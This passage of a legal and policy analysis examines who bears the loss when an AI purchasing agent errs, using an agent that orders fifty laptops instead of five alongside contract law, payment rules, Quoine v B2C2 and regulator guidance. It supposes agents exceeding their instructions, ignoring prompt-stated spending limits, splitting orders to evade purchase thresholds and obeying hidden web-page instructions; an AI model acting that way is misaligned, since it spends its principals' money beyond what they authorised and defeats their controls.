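There is a good argument for letting customers keep their refund rights when the bank can see the agent's limits. It is reasonable to hold customers liable for payments by a family member who disobeys them, because the bank can't know what they agreed at home. But if the bank has a mandate allowing the agent to spend $500, it can refuse a payment of $5,000. It can't judge whether the agent chose a bad flight, and if banks had to refund those mistakes too, they might block agents altogether. Goodwin notes that banks can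 already restrict agents' use of their cards and logins.

A consumer may also have a claim under Regulation E against the agent's provider. According to the CFPB's FAQs, a company counts as a financial institution if it holds consumers' money, or if it issues a means of access to their accounts and agrees to provide transfer services. An agent provider that runs its own wallet could meet this test and would then have to investigate errors as a bank does. Its terms of service couldn't waive the consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. But a wrong purchase may not count as an error if the transfer was for exactly the amount the agent requested.

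Goodwin, Freshfields and Clemens cite no court ruling or regulator's decision on whether a payment is unauthorised because an AI agent exceeded its instructions. Freshfields, writing about the UK and EU in May 2026, describes a lack of guidance. In August 2025, the US CFPB asked who may act as a consumer's "representative", but that question concerned access to financial data.

Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might model their approach to fraud carried out through an agent on their rules for authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money. Under those rules, the payer's bank must reimburse most victims up to £85,000, and the recipient's bank covers half the cost. It would be a large step to extend the rules to payments to an honest supplier who delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

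### American Express's purchase protection

A company can promise to cover mistakes that the law doesn't. In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. The summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit it to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered, and it must send American Express a record of the purchase that the cardholder approved. An error qualifies if the purchase differs from that record.

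The cardholder must first try to return the goods, if possible. Regulation E doesn't let banks require such a step before investigating, but this protection adds to the cardholder's ordinary dispute rights. The protection can cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

Many claims would depend on the details in the approved record. etailment's *American Express* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants travel insurance only if the agent has booked the flights. If the agent buys the insurance without a flight, the deviation is easy to prove. A record that approved five laptops would support a claim if the agent ordered fifty, but a record that set only a $50,000 budget wouldn't.

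American Express said it would also protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent caused the error, according to *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026). It would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud instead.

Cardholders can't rely on this protection yet. The terms describe it as applying "in the future". American Express has yet to provide the full conditions and reserves the right to change them. The protection also depends on the company's Intent Intelligence framework, which was not yet in use in October 2026.

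According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of purchasing agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. These requirements should prevent some errors and make others easier to prove, but they don't guarantee the user a refund.

### Getting back the money for forty-five laptops

If the agent paid by card, the firm's best chance to act was before the goods left at 08:00. Many suppliers reserve the money when they accept an order and collect it only when they ship. If the manager had called at 07:30, the supplier could have reduced the order to five laptops and collected €4,500, without needing to refund anything. At 09:00 she can still ask the supplier to take back forty-five laptops and refund €40,500, probably minus the cost of return freight.

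If the supplier refuses, a chargeback will probably fail because the firm gave the agent the card, the supplier shipped what the agent ordered, and the charge matches the order. The manager would have a better case if the supplier had confirmed five laptops or charged twice for the same order. She shouldn't claim that a thief used the card, because that would be false and the supplier's records would probably disprove it.

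The supplier received the instant transfer at 02:01. The firm's bank can send a recall request, but the supplier may refuse, and it has little reason to agree before the laptops are back in its warehouse. If the delivery turns out to be incomplete, the firm can't request a chargeback as it could with a card, so it would have to negotiate or sue.

A refund doesn't by itself cancel the debt for the goods. If the bank returned €45,000 while the contract for fifty laptops remained valid, the supplier could still demand the price. The same applies to a consumer who reclaims a direct debit for a subscription that is still running. Whether the buyer can withdraw from the contract is a separate legal question. When the manager negotiates with the supplier, she should therefore ask for both the €40,500 and written confirmation that the order for the extra forty-five laptops is cancelled.

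## Can a contract made by an agent be undone?

A firm can usually get out of a contract its agent made by mistake only if the other side agrees, or if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. Consumers in the EU can return many online purchases within 14 days for any reason, but firms don't have this right. If the supplier refuses to take back the forty-five extra laptops, the firm will have to argue that the order doesn't bind it.

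### Whose order was it?

The firm may first try to blame the agent, but Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting rules this out. The parties can agree on how to attribute their systems' actions, for instance in a contract or by accepting a marketplace's rules. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose".

In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefits, what the contract is for, and what is customary between the parties. The laptop firm put its agent to work, set its budget and gets the laptops, so the order is the firm's own, even if another company runs the agent's software. The firm may have a claim against that company, but the Model Law leaves such claims to other laws.

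If the same rule applied to Matt Robb, he could argue that he used Muse to answer questions about his keyboard, not to accept offers. This argument is weak because the test is objective. It doesn't require users to know about each step their system takes, or a court to establish what they were thinking.

Under Article 7(3), a user also can't disown an act solely because the outcome was unexpected. But attributing the act to the user doesn't determine who is liable, and the user can still rely on other rules, such as the law of mistake. Article 7 also doesn't determine whether a message is genuine. If a criminal had sent the laptop order in the firm's name without using the agent, the dispute would be about authentication.

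### When the seller should have known

Article 8 of the Model Law protects users against some actions of an automated system that they could not reasonably have expected, if they meet two conditions. The parties can agree to different rules, so a supplier could require buyers to accept responsibility for everything their agents order.

The first condition is that the firm "could not reasonably have expected" the act. A court would judge this objectively, as of the moment the agent acted, considering the type of transaction and how the parties usually deal with each other. It could also consider what the firm knew about its agent's design, although UNCITRAL notes that users may not understand such information. Participants in the drafting described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms.

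The firm would argue that it asked for five laptops and had no reason to expect fifty. The supplier would reply that the firm allowed its agent to spend €50,000 a month without approval, and that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. If courts accept the supplier's second argument, Article 8 will protect users less as agents' weaknesses become better known.

The second condition is that the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm didn't expect the order. This is harder for the firm to prove, because fifty laptops at the normal price could be a legitimate order. Ten identical orders within ten minutes look much more like a fault. The firm's case would be stronger still if the supplier had received a signed mandate for five laptops and accepted an order for fifty.

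If the firm meets both conditions, the supplier can't rely on the order, so the firm can deny that there is a contract or that the contract includes a particular term. For example, if the agent ordered the right number of laptops but unexpectedly accepted a three-year maintenance plan, the firm could try to remove only the plan.

Article 8 applies whether the AI system worked as designed, had a programming error or suffered outside interference. It could therefore help a user whose agent obeyed hidden instructions on a web page. But it doesn't specify who has to prove what, so national rules of evidence decide that. Proof may be difficult if nobody can explain why the agent chose fifty.

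Countries that enact the Model Law can leave Article 8 out. Its drafters assumed that existing law, such as the rules on mistake, could deal with unexpected outcomes. Some thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might interfere with basic concepts of national law or established trade practice. Others thought it could fill gaps in some countries' laws. Article 8 departs from UNCITRAL's aim of avoiding separate contract rules for software, since a buyer who sends an order by post can't use it.

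### Errors made by a person

A different rule, Article 14 of the UN's 2005 Convention on electronic communications, covers input errors by a person who interacts with an automated system. UNCITRAL gives the example of someone who presses the wrong key while ordering through a website, and says Article 8 of the Model Law doesn't cover such errors.

A typical case for Article 14 would be an employee who meant to order five laptops on a foreign supplier's website but typed 50. It is not a typical case if the firm's AI agent changes five to 50, because no person entered the wrong number. If an employee typed 50 in the instructions to the agent, a person did make the error, but the agent ordered 50 from the supplier, as instructed. The firm would have to argue that a mistake in instructing its own software counts as an input error in its dealings with the supplier.

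### Returns and unexpected purchases by consumers

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that their agent made a mistake or that the shop should have noticed it. Unlike a payment refund, withdrawal ends the contract. The consumer normally pays for returning the goods.

The 14-day withdrawal period for goods starts at delivery, so a consumer will usually find out about an unwanted purchase in time. For services, the period starts when the contract is made. If an agent signs a one-year electricity contract and the household first notices it on a monthly bill, the right to withdraw has probably expired. If the trader failed to inform the consumer of this right, the consumer has up to 12 more months to use it.

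The withdrawal right doesn't cover many of the purchases people may want to leave to an agent, including food that spoils quickly, goods made to order, hotel rooms and event tickets for a particular date, downloads that have started with the consumer's consent, and flights. The directive also doesn't protect businesses, so a firm whose agent ordered fifty standard laptops online could not use it to return them, although a consumer could.

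The European Law Institute's model rules for consumers would add protection that doesn't depend on a 14-day period. According to the Institute's summary, Article 22 limits how far an assistant's acts are attributed to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Under the Model Law, by contrast, even a surprising act is still attributed to the user, and the question is whether the other party may rely on it.

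A consumer who asked for five laptops would have a good argument under Article 22 if the assistant ordered fifty. The argument would be weaker if the consumer had asked for "as many as you can get for €50,000". The Institute's summary mentions no requirement that the trader knew or should have known of the problem. If Article 22 has no such requirement, an honest shop that has already sent the goods could lose the sale.

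Someone else may have to compensate the shop. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers the liability of an assistant's supplier to third parties. Making the supplier pay would make sense if a fault in the assistant caused the order, because the supplier could correct the fault for every customer. It makes less sense if the consumer gave vague instructions.

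### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

Businesses can agree on their own rules before their agents start trading. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) propose terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Two firms could put the terms in a framework agreement, or a marketplace could include them in its conditions for users. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies had not yet approved.

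The draft gives three definitions of an unexpected outcome. The table applies them to the laptop order, assuming the firm's contract with its supplier allows the agent to buy up to €50,000 of equipment a month and sets no limit on quantities.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | The agent changed five to fifty | An employee typed fifty |
|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No, the contract allows the order | No, for the same reason |
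| is one the parties could not reasonably expect, given the type of system and its purposes | Perhaps, depending on past orders and how reliable the agent is | Probably not, as the agent followed its instructions |
| deviates from the limits or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if the request for five counts as an objective | No |

The first definition is the easiest to apply because both sides can read the contract. If the contract limited each order to ten laptops, an order for fifty would be unexpected, whatever caused it. But another proposed term requires the firm to give its agent the limits stated in the contract. A firm that left its agent free to order fifty could breach that term, even if it did not have to honor the order.

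If the firm's agent misread the request, the third definition helps the firm most. It is also the riskiest for the supplier, who can't see what the firm told its agent. The supplier might insist on getting the agent's limits in advance, for example in a signed mandate.

Each definition can be combined with rules on what happens next. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four options:

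- The firm isn't bound by an unexpected outcome and has no duty to notify the supplier.
- The firm can object promptly to an act it could not reasonably expect, and the two sides then review it and may agree that it doesn't count.
- The firm isn't bound and must promptly notify the supplier of this, but it can instead choose to accept the order by giving notice.
- The firm isn't bound if it notifies the supplier promptly, but otherwise stays bound.

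The first option lets the firm wait to see whether it can use the laptops while the supplier assumes the sale is valid. The second gives the firm little protection because the supplier can simply disagree. The third requires notice but doesn't settle what happens if the firm stays silent. The fourth is the clearest, since a supplier who hears nothing can eventually rely on the sale. But the draft doesn't define "promptly". A message at 09:05 is quick for a person who arrived at 09:00, but it comes more than an hour after the laptops left the warehouse.

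None of the options requires the supplier to have known about the mistake, so they can protect a buyer better than Article 8 does. But the supplier has to agree to them and may ask for something in return. The parties can also list the agents they accept. Under one version of the terms, a firm that switches to an unlisted agent can't claim that an outcome was unexpected and must compensate the other side for losses.

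### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court might treat such a mistake without special rules. The dispute was over automated trades in the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. Quoine ran a trading platform and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, which are standing offers that make sure others can always buy and sell. B2C2 traded there with its own software.

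On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and the existing ones slowly ran out. On 19 April the platform calculated, based on the few offers left, that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

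B2C2's software normally set its prices from other offers on the platform. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 bitcoin the ether was worth. The platform settled the trades immediately, although the two customers buying the ether didn't have enough bitcoin to pay.

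Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible", but a risk statement on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this warning was not part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given users enough notice of it.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. The law of mistake can release a party who has misunderstood an essential term if the other party knows of the misunderstanding. For example, a seller who quotes a price per pound but means per piece may escape the contract if the buyer realised the error. In Singapore, a court may also help if the other party only should have known of the mistake, but that party must also have acted unconscionably,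 for instance by exploiting the mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected the argument. They found that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would function properly, but had not been mistaken about a term of the trades, since both sides' software had worked as programmed. The majority compared the malfunction to a lie Quoine had told its customers without B2C2's involvement. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages to be decided later.

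### Whose knowledge counts?

No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when its software made them. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen knew from when he programmed the software until the trades. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

According to the evidence, Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had lowered it twice, to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed. In the majority's view, the parties had chosen to trade automatically without keeping a right to review the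 results, and a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test almost impossible to meet. A programmer would have to foresee the particular malfunction, or believe that nobody could ever accept the price for a legitimate reason. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and B2C2's own email showed what that was. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious breakdown.

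Mance's test is more convincing when the price is 250 times the market rate. It treats automated trades more like trades between people, where a buyer can't exploit an offer they recognise as a mistake. Under the majority's test, a trader is better off not checking for such mistakes. But Mance's test makes contracts less certain, because a court may reopen a trade that both programs carried out correctly.

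The laptop firm would probably lose under either test. The person who programmed the supplier's web shop had no reason to think that an order for fifty laptops must be a mistake, and a reasonable supplier who saw the order at 02:00 wouldn't have thought so either. If the agent had offered €225,000 for each €900 laptop, the dissent's test would help the firm much more than the majority's. An order for the wrong quantity at a normal price is harder to undo because it looks like a genuine order.

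It is also unclear how far the majority's test applies to AI agents. The Singapore Court of Appeal was considering deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. A language model may respond differently to the same request, so a court can learn less about a particular order from the developer's intentions. The developer may never have heard of the firm or its supplier. A court could instead consider what the person running the agent knew, which the majority also thought relevant. Participants in the drafting of the Model Law discussed a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but decided to leave the question to judges.

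B2C2's software and the platform's buying program did what their programmers intended, but an agent that turns an order for five into an order for fifty does not. The firm may therefore have a more plausible claim that it was mistaken about a contract term, the quantity, though it would still have to show what the supplier knew.

### Cancelling trades under a platform's rules

A platform can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing with its users in advance on when it may cancel a trade. UNCITRAL mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions under their rules, and Article 8(2) of the Model Law preserves such rules. EU law also lets an exchange cancel trades if its own systems malfunction, which is close to what happened at Quoine. Such a rule would have made it unnecessary to establish what Boonen was thinking when he wrote his software.

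Quoine's warning about aberrant values could have served this purpose if users had properly agreed to it. But the warning set no price limit or deadline, and it conflicted with the term that made completed orders irreversible. Traders need to know whether the platform can still take back a large profit.

An online marketplace could adopt a similar rule for unusual quantities. For example, it could let a buyer cancel any order more than five times larger than its previous largest, as long as the goods haven't shipped. The laptop order would qualify, but the firm would notice it an hour after dispatch, so the rule would help only if the marketplace held such orders until mid-morning. Trades are easier to reverse because a trading platform can do it by changing account balances, whereas the supplier would have to retrieve forty-five laptops from a truck.

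### What the seller stands to lose

The more a supplier has acted on an order, the more it stands to lose if the contract is undone. At 02:01 the supplier has done little except reserve the laptops. It may then turn away another customer, order replacement stock or promise its own supplier a larger purchase. From 08:00 it also has to pay for freight. If the firm opens the boxes, the supplier may have to sell the laptops as used.

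Resale also complicates a reversal. If the firm has already sold ten of the laptops to a business partner, it can't return those without taking them from someone who did nothing wrong. In *Quoine*, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before the platform reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, but Mance would still have allowed courts to refuse one that would harm an innocent third party. The European Law Institute's draft terms also bind only the firms that agree to them, so a firm can't use them to take goods back from a later buyer.

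Easy cancellation could also encourage false claims. If laptop prices fell by 10% the day after the order, a firm that had wanted all fifty could blame its agent, cancel, and save €4,500 by buying them elsewhere. A short deadline for notice would limit this, and the original request could help to show whether the firm wanted only five.

Article 8 and the majority's approach in *Quoine* mostly lead to an all-or-nothing result, but the two sides can often do better by negotiating. Suppose cancelling the sale would cost the supplier €2,800 in freight and lost profit, while the firm would lose €8,100 by reselling the forty-five laptops at 20% below what it paid. If the firm pays the supplier €4,000 to take them back, the supplier receives €1,200 more than it loses from the cancellation, and the firm saves €4,100 compared with reselling. The firm could agree on a cancellation fee like this with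 its regular suppliers before its agent places the first order.

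## Who must provide the override, and what do supervisors check?

Several parties can block or undo part of an agent's purchase, but usually none controls all of it. Supervisors in the UK, Singapore and the United States mostly hold firms responsible for the agents they use. As of late 2026, none of the six supervisors discussed here appears to have issued a binding rule requiring a person to approve an agent's purchases.

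### What each party controls

The table shows what each party could do about the order for fifty laptops.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Make the agent ask first, or halt it | Cancel an order the supplier has accepted |
| The firm using the agent | Set the budget, choose who approves orders, revoke logins | Force the supplier to take the laptops back |
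| The manager in charge of the agent | Approve or refuse an order, if the agent asks her in time | Act on an order she doesn't know about |
| The supplier | Hold, reduce or cancel the order | Know that the firm wanted five |
| The bank or card issuer | Refuse a payment above a limit | See the quantity, or cancel the debt |

A law that requires only agent providers to offer a stop button, or only banks to block payments on request, can't release the firm from an order the supplier has already accepted. A law that makes suppliers hold large orders for a few hours would give the firm time to cancel before it owes anything, but the agent might buy from a foreign supplier that the law doesn't cover.

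A duty on one company works best when that company plays several roles. Amazon runs Auto Buy, operates the shop and charges the customer's card, so it can act on a cancellation at every stage. Fowler's egg purchase involved OpenAI, Instacart and his card issuer. To protect someone like him, a law would have to make the agent's provider pass on a stop request, and make the shop and the card issuer act on it.

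Payment providers also need information from others. Freshfields points out that these providers must decide whether to accept payments from agents, how to verify an agent, and whether they can keep payments consistent with the payer's instructions. A bank can't check a payment against instructions it has never received, so a duty to check would require the firm using the agent, or the agent's provider, to send them.

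### The UK's guidance on agents and consumers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK competition and consumer law, published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the guidance makes a business as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses a refund therefore can't send the customer to the software company.

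RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists the CMA's core expectations as clear disclosure, training and testing, continued monitoring, and prompt correction of problems. Approval of individual transactions isn't among them. The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, but since April 2025 a business that breaks the consumer law it explains can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. No business appears to have been fined over an AI agent's purchase so far.

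The CMA wrote the guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by answering queries or processing refunds. It is less useful to consumers who use their own agents to shop. However, a company that provides a shopping agent also has customers, and it could be misleading them if it advertises an approval step that often fails.

### UK payment rules

The UK has no payment rule specific to AI agents, so the ordinary rules on authentication and on refunds for unauthorised payments apply. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced that it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) describes this as a step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology.

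The government is reviewing those rules too. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) ran from 14 July to 6 October. Its questions cover authentication and liability for agent payments, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* reports that the Treasury expects to repeal parts of the payment legislation and replace them with FCA rules. The FCA might then be able to require spending limits or approval for agent payments without a new act of Parliament.

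The FCA's powers depend on its "regulatory perimeter", the boundary around the activities it regulates. The perimeter includes banks but may exclude a company that provides an agent and never holds money or starts a payment itself. In that case, the FCA could require a bank to block an agent's payments on request, but might be unable to make the provider's agent ask for approval before paying. Pinsent Masons expects the Mills review, a study of AI in retail finance carried out for the FCA, to lead to a review of the perimeter.

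### Singapore's guidelines for banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses an institution's risk.

According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions need oversight by senior management, an inventory of the AI they use and the ability to assess its risks by October 2027. A year later, they must also be able to test and monitor their systems and keep them under human control.

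If an institution can't reduce the risks of an outside supplier's AI to a level it accepts, the guidelines expect it only to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Before switching off the AI, a bank needs to know which payments and customer services depend on it. The 2025 draft also expected staff to have the authority and technical understanding to intervene, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

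In July 2026 MAS published a more specific proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with banks and technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent declares its intended action. The checkpoint then establishes whether the institution has authorised the action, assesses it, and can refer it to a person. It also keeps a record. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR uses this design because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026).

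*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, who no longer speaks for MAS, asked why an AI agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb that people shouldn't give agents permissions beyond their own. But even equal limits may be too loose, because agents work faster. If a faulty routine orders five laptops for €4,500 once an hour from 02:00, it will have spent €31,500 by 09:00. An agent that makes the same order once a minute will have spent €1.89 million. Speed is another reason to limit an agent's running total.

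### US brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, added AI agents as a new topic in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's concerns include agents that act without a person's approval, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

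FINRA suggests that brokers decide where to involve a person and how to restrict what an agent can do. It describes these as controls that firms "may want to consider" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Its 2026 oversight report creates no new rules, but FINRA's examiners will look at how brokers manage AI, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* explains.

Brokers must already have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep them within the law, whatever tools they use. A broker that lets an agent trade without any human oversight would have to convince an examiner that its supervision is still reasonable. FINRA has since asked brokers how they are approaching agents, but it doesn't appear to have brought a case involving one.

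### US consumer protection

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces Regulation E and Regulation Z but appears to have no rule or guidance on AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, found none in November 2026. Payments Dive reported that in January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretive rule to reinforce the right to dispute errors in digital payments. The CFPB withdrew the proposal that May.

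Its enforcement shows why a right to redress also needs a supervisor. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Block, the owner of the payment app Cash App, to pay $175 million. It had found that Block's fraud detection was inadequate and that Block had failed to investigate unauthorised transactions properly, even though customers already had a legal right to an investigation. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, also recalls the CFPB's December 2024 lawsuit against three large banks and the company behind Zelle, a bank transfer service, over an estimated $870 million in consumer losses. The CFPB dropped that lawsuit in March 2025.

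The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law against most companies other than banks, doesn't appear to have a rule on purchasing agents either. But its general power to act against unfair practices could apply to them. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the FTC complained about children's purchases in apps. The FTC said Apple hadn't told parents that entering a password for one purchase also opened a 15-minute window in which a child could buy more without it.

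The FTC's settlement with Apple required the company to get customers' express, informed consent before charging them. If customers agreed to future charges, Apple had to let them withdraw that consent at any time. The settlement bound only Apple, but the FTC could apply similar reasoning to a shopping agent with an "always allow" setting. A provider that didn't explain how much the setting permits, or made it hard to switch off, would have a weak defense.

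### Who may spend the US government's money?

In US federal purchasing, a contract normally binds the government only if a contracting officer made it. The officer holds a written certificate, called a warrant, that states the limits of their authority. If a warrant covers contracts of up to $250,000, the officer can't bind the government to one for $300,000.

Suppliers to the government generally can't rely on a representative's apparent authority, as they can with a private firm. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local agent for a government-owned insurer accepted Idaho farmers' replanted wheat for coverage, though regulations excluded it. The Supreme Court held that the insurer didn't have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority.

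An agency therefore has a stronger defence than the laptop firm if its AI agent exceeds its authority. The supplier may have no contract, even if the order came through a valid login. An official with enough authority can approve the order afterwards (ratification) but doesn't have to. The cost falls on suppliers, who may have shipped goods in good faith.

An agent's preset limits can't replace a warrant, because agencies give warrants to people based on their experience and training. A contracting officer could probably use an agent to send an order the officer has already decided on. It is much less clear whether the officer could give an agent $50,000 and let it choose the supplier and quantity. Before making a contract, the officer must ensure that it meets legal requirements, such as those on competition, which is difficult if the agent hasn't yet chosen what to buy.

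Government purchase cards leave more room for agents. Agencies let employees use them for small purchases, mostly up to $15,000 each, under written authority and with spending limits. An agent could work within the cardholder's limits, but the cardholder would remain responsible. Employees must not split a larger purchase into small ones to avoid the rules that apply above the threshold. If an agency needs fifty laptops for $45,000, an agent programmed to buy them in ten orders of $4,500 could break that rule even if each order was within the card limit.

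### Can a spending limit count as an internal control?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies listed in the United States, so it wouldn't cover the laptop firm if the firm is private. Besides the section 302 certifications, the Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year under section 404. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls.

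Clemens thinks it is unclear whether an agent's limits count as such a control, but the law's wording suggests that they can. Under the Act's rules, these controls include reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as management and directors have authorised. A 1977 accounting law refers to management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can cover a type of purchase in advance, so neither law appears to require a person to approve each purchase.

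If the purchasing system blocks every order above €5,000, an auditor can test whether the limit works by submitting an order for €5,001 and checking that the system rejects it. The auditor can also check who can change the limit. A test provides much weaker evidence when the limit is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the agent may obey it a hundred times and ignore it the next time.

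Auditors also treat the ability to override a control as a risk, since managers can use it to hide fraud. The firm can reduce this risk by letting any manager block an order but requiring two people to raise a limit. It should log both blocked orders and raised limits.

Even a well-tested control might not catch the order for fifty laptops. The order was within the €50,000 that management had authorised. Accounts departments often compare the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice before paying, but here all three would show fifty. A €45,000 mistake is also too small to distort a large company's accounts, which the Act is mainly meant to protect. A company can therefore pass its audit and still have no quick way to stop its agent.

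### Prescribed controls or liability for losses?

A government that wants people to have a working override can require controls, such as an approval step, a spending limit or a stop button. It can also make someone pay for an agent's mistakes and let that party decide how to prevent them.

Prescribed controls can work before anyone loses money. A supervisor can test a stop button without waiting for an accident, and a consumer doesn't have to sue to benefit from it. These controls are also useful against harm that money can't undo, such as the disclosure of Robb's address.

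But the right amount of human involvement is hard to prescribe. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of one bank's customer service agent. A rule that requires approval too often could cost more than the mistakes it prevents, especially since reviewers miss many mistakes. A firm may also provide the required approval screen without checking whether it works.

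Making providers liable for their agents' mistakes avoids the need to choose one control for everyone. Suppose one order in 1,000 goes wrong and costs €300 on average, or €0.30 per order placed. A liable provider would gain from an automatic quantity check that costs €0.05 per order and prevents half of these mistakes, since it would avoid €0.15 in losses per order. It wouldn't pay €1 per order for human review, which would cost more than the mistakes themselves. If customers bear the losses, the provider has less reason to add either control.

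This works only if the party that pays could have prevented the mistake. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' errors, even though they can't see whether an agent misread a request. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, has identified gaps in the law but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. Its members would have to pay if regulators made banks liable, so they have a reason to be cautious.

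The UK's rule that payment firms must reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud offers some evidence on the effect of liability. The rule took effect in October 2024. Customers made 126,000 claims between then and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. The regulators report that firms are improving their controls, but they credit the FCA's monitoring of each firm's fraud data. Liability may have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of supervision or other causes.

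Firms that bear their own losses can still neglect controls. Citigroup stood to lose its own money on a mistaken trade, yet its London desk lacked a limit that its New York desk had used for years. A firm may underestimate the risk of a rare mistake, and a small agent provider may go bankrupt before compensating its customers.

The case for requiring a control is therefore strongest when it is cheap to provide and other parties can't easily replace it. An agent's provider should have to offer a working way to stop the agent, and a bank should have to enforce any limit its customer sets. Approval thresholds are better left to the firms and consumers using the agents, since they know what they want to buy.

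Liability could then depend on what each party could check. A bank would pay if it let through a transfer above the customer's limit, a supplier if it shipped more than a signed mandate allowed, and a provider if its agent skipped an approval that the provider had promised it would request. The laptop firm would still pay for its fifty laptops if the only limit it had set was a €50,000 budget, unless the provider had promised that the agent would ask first.
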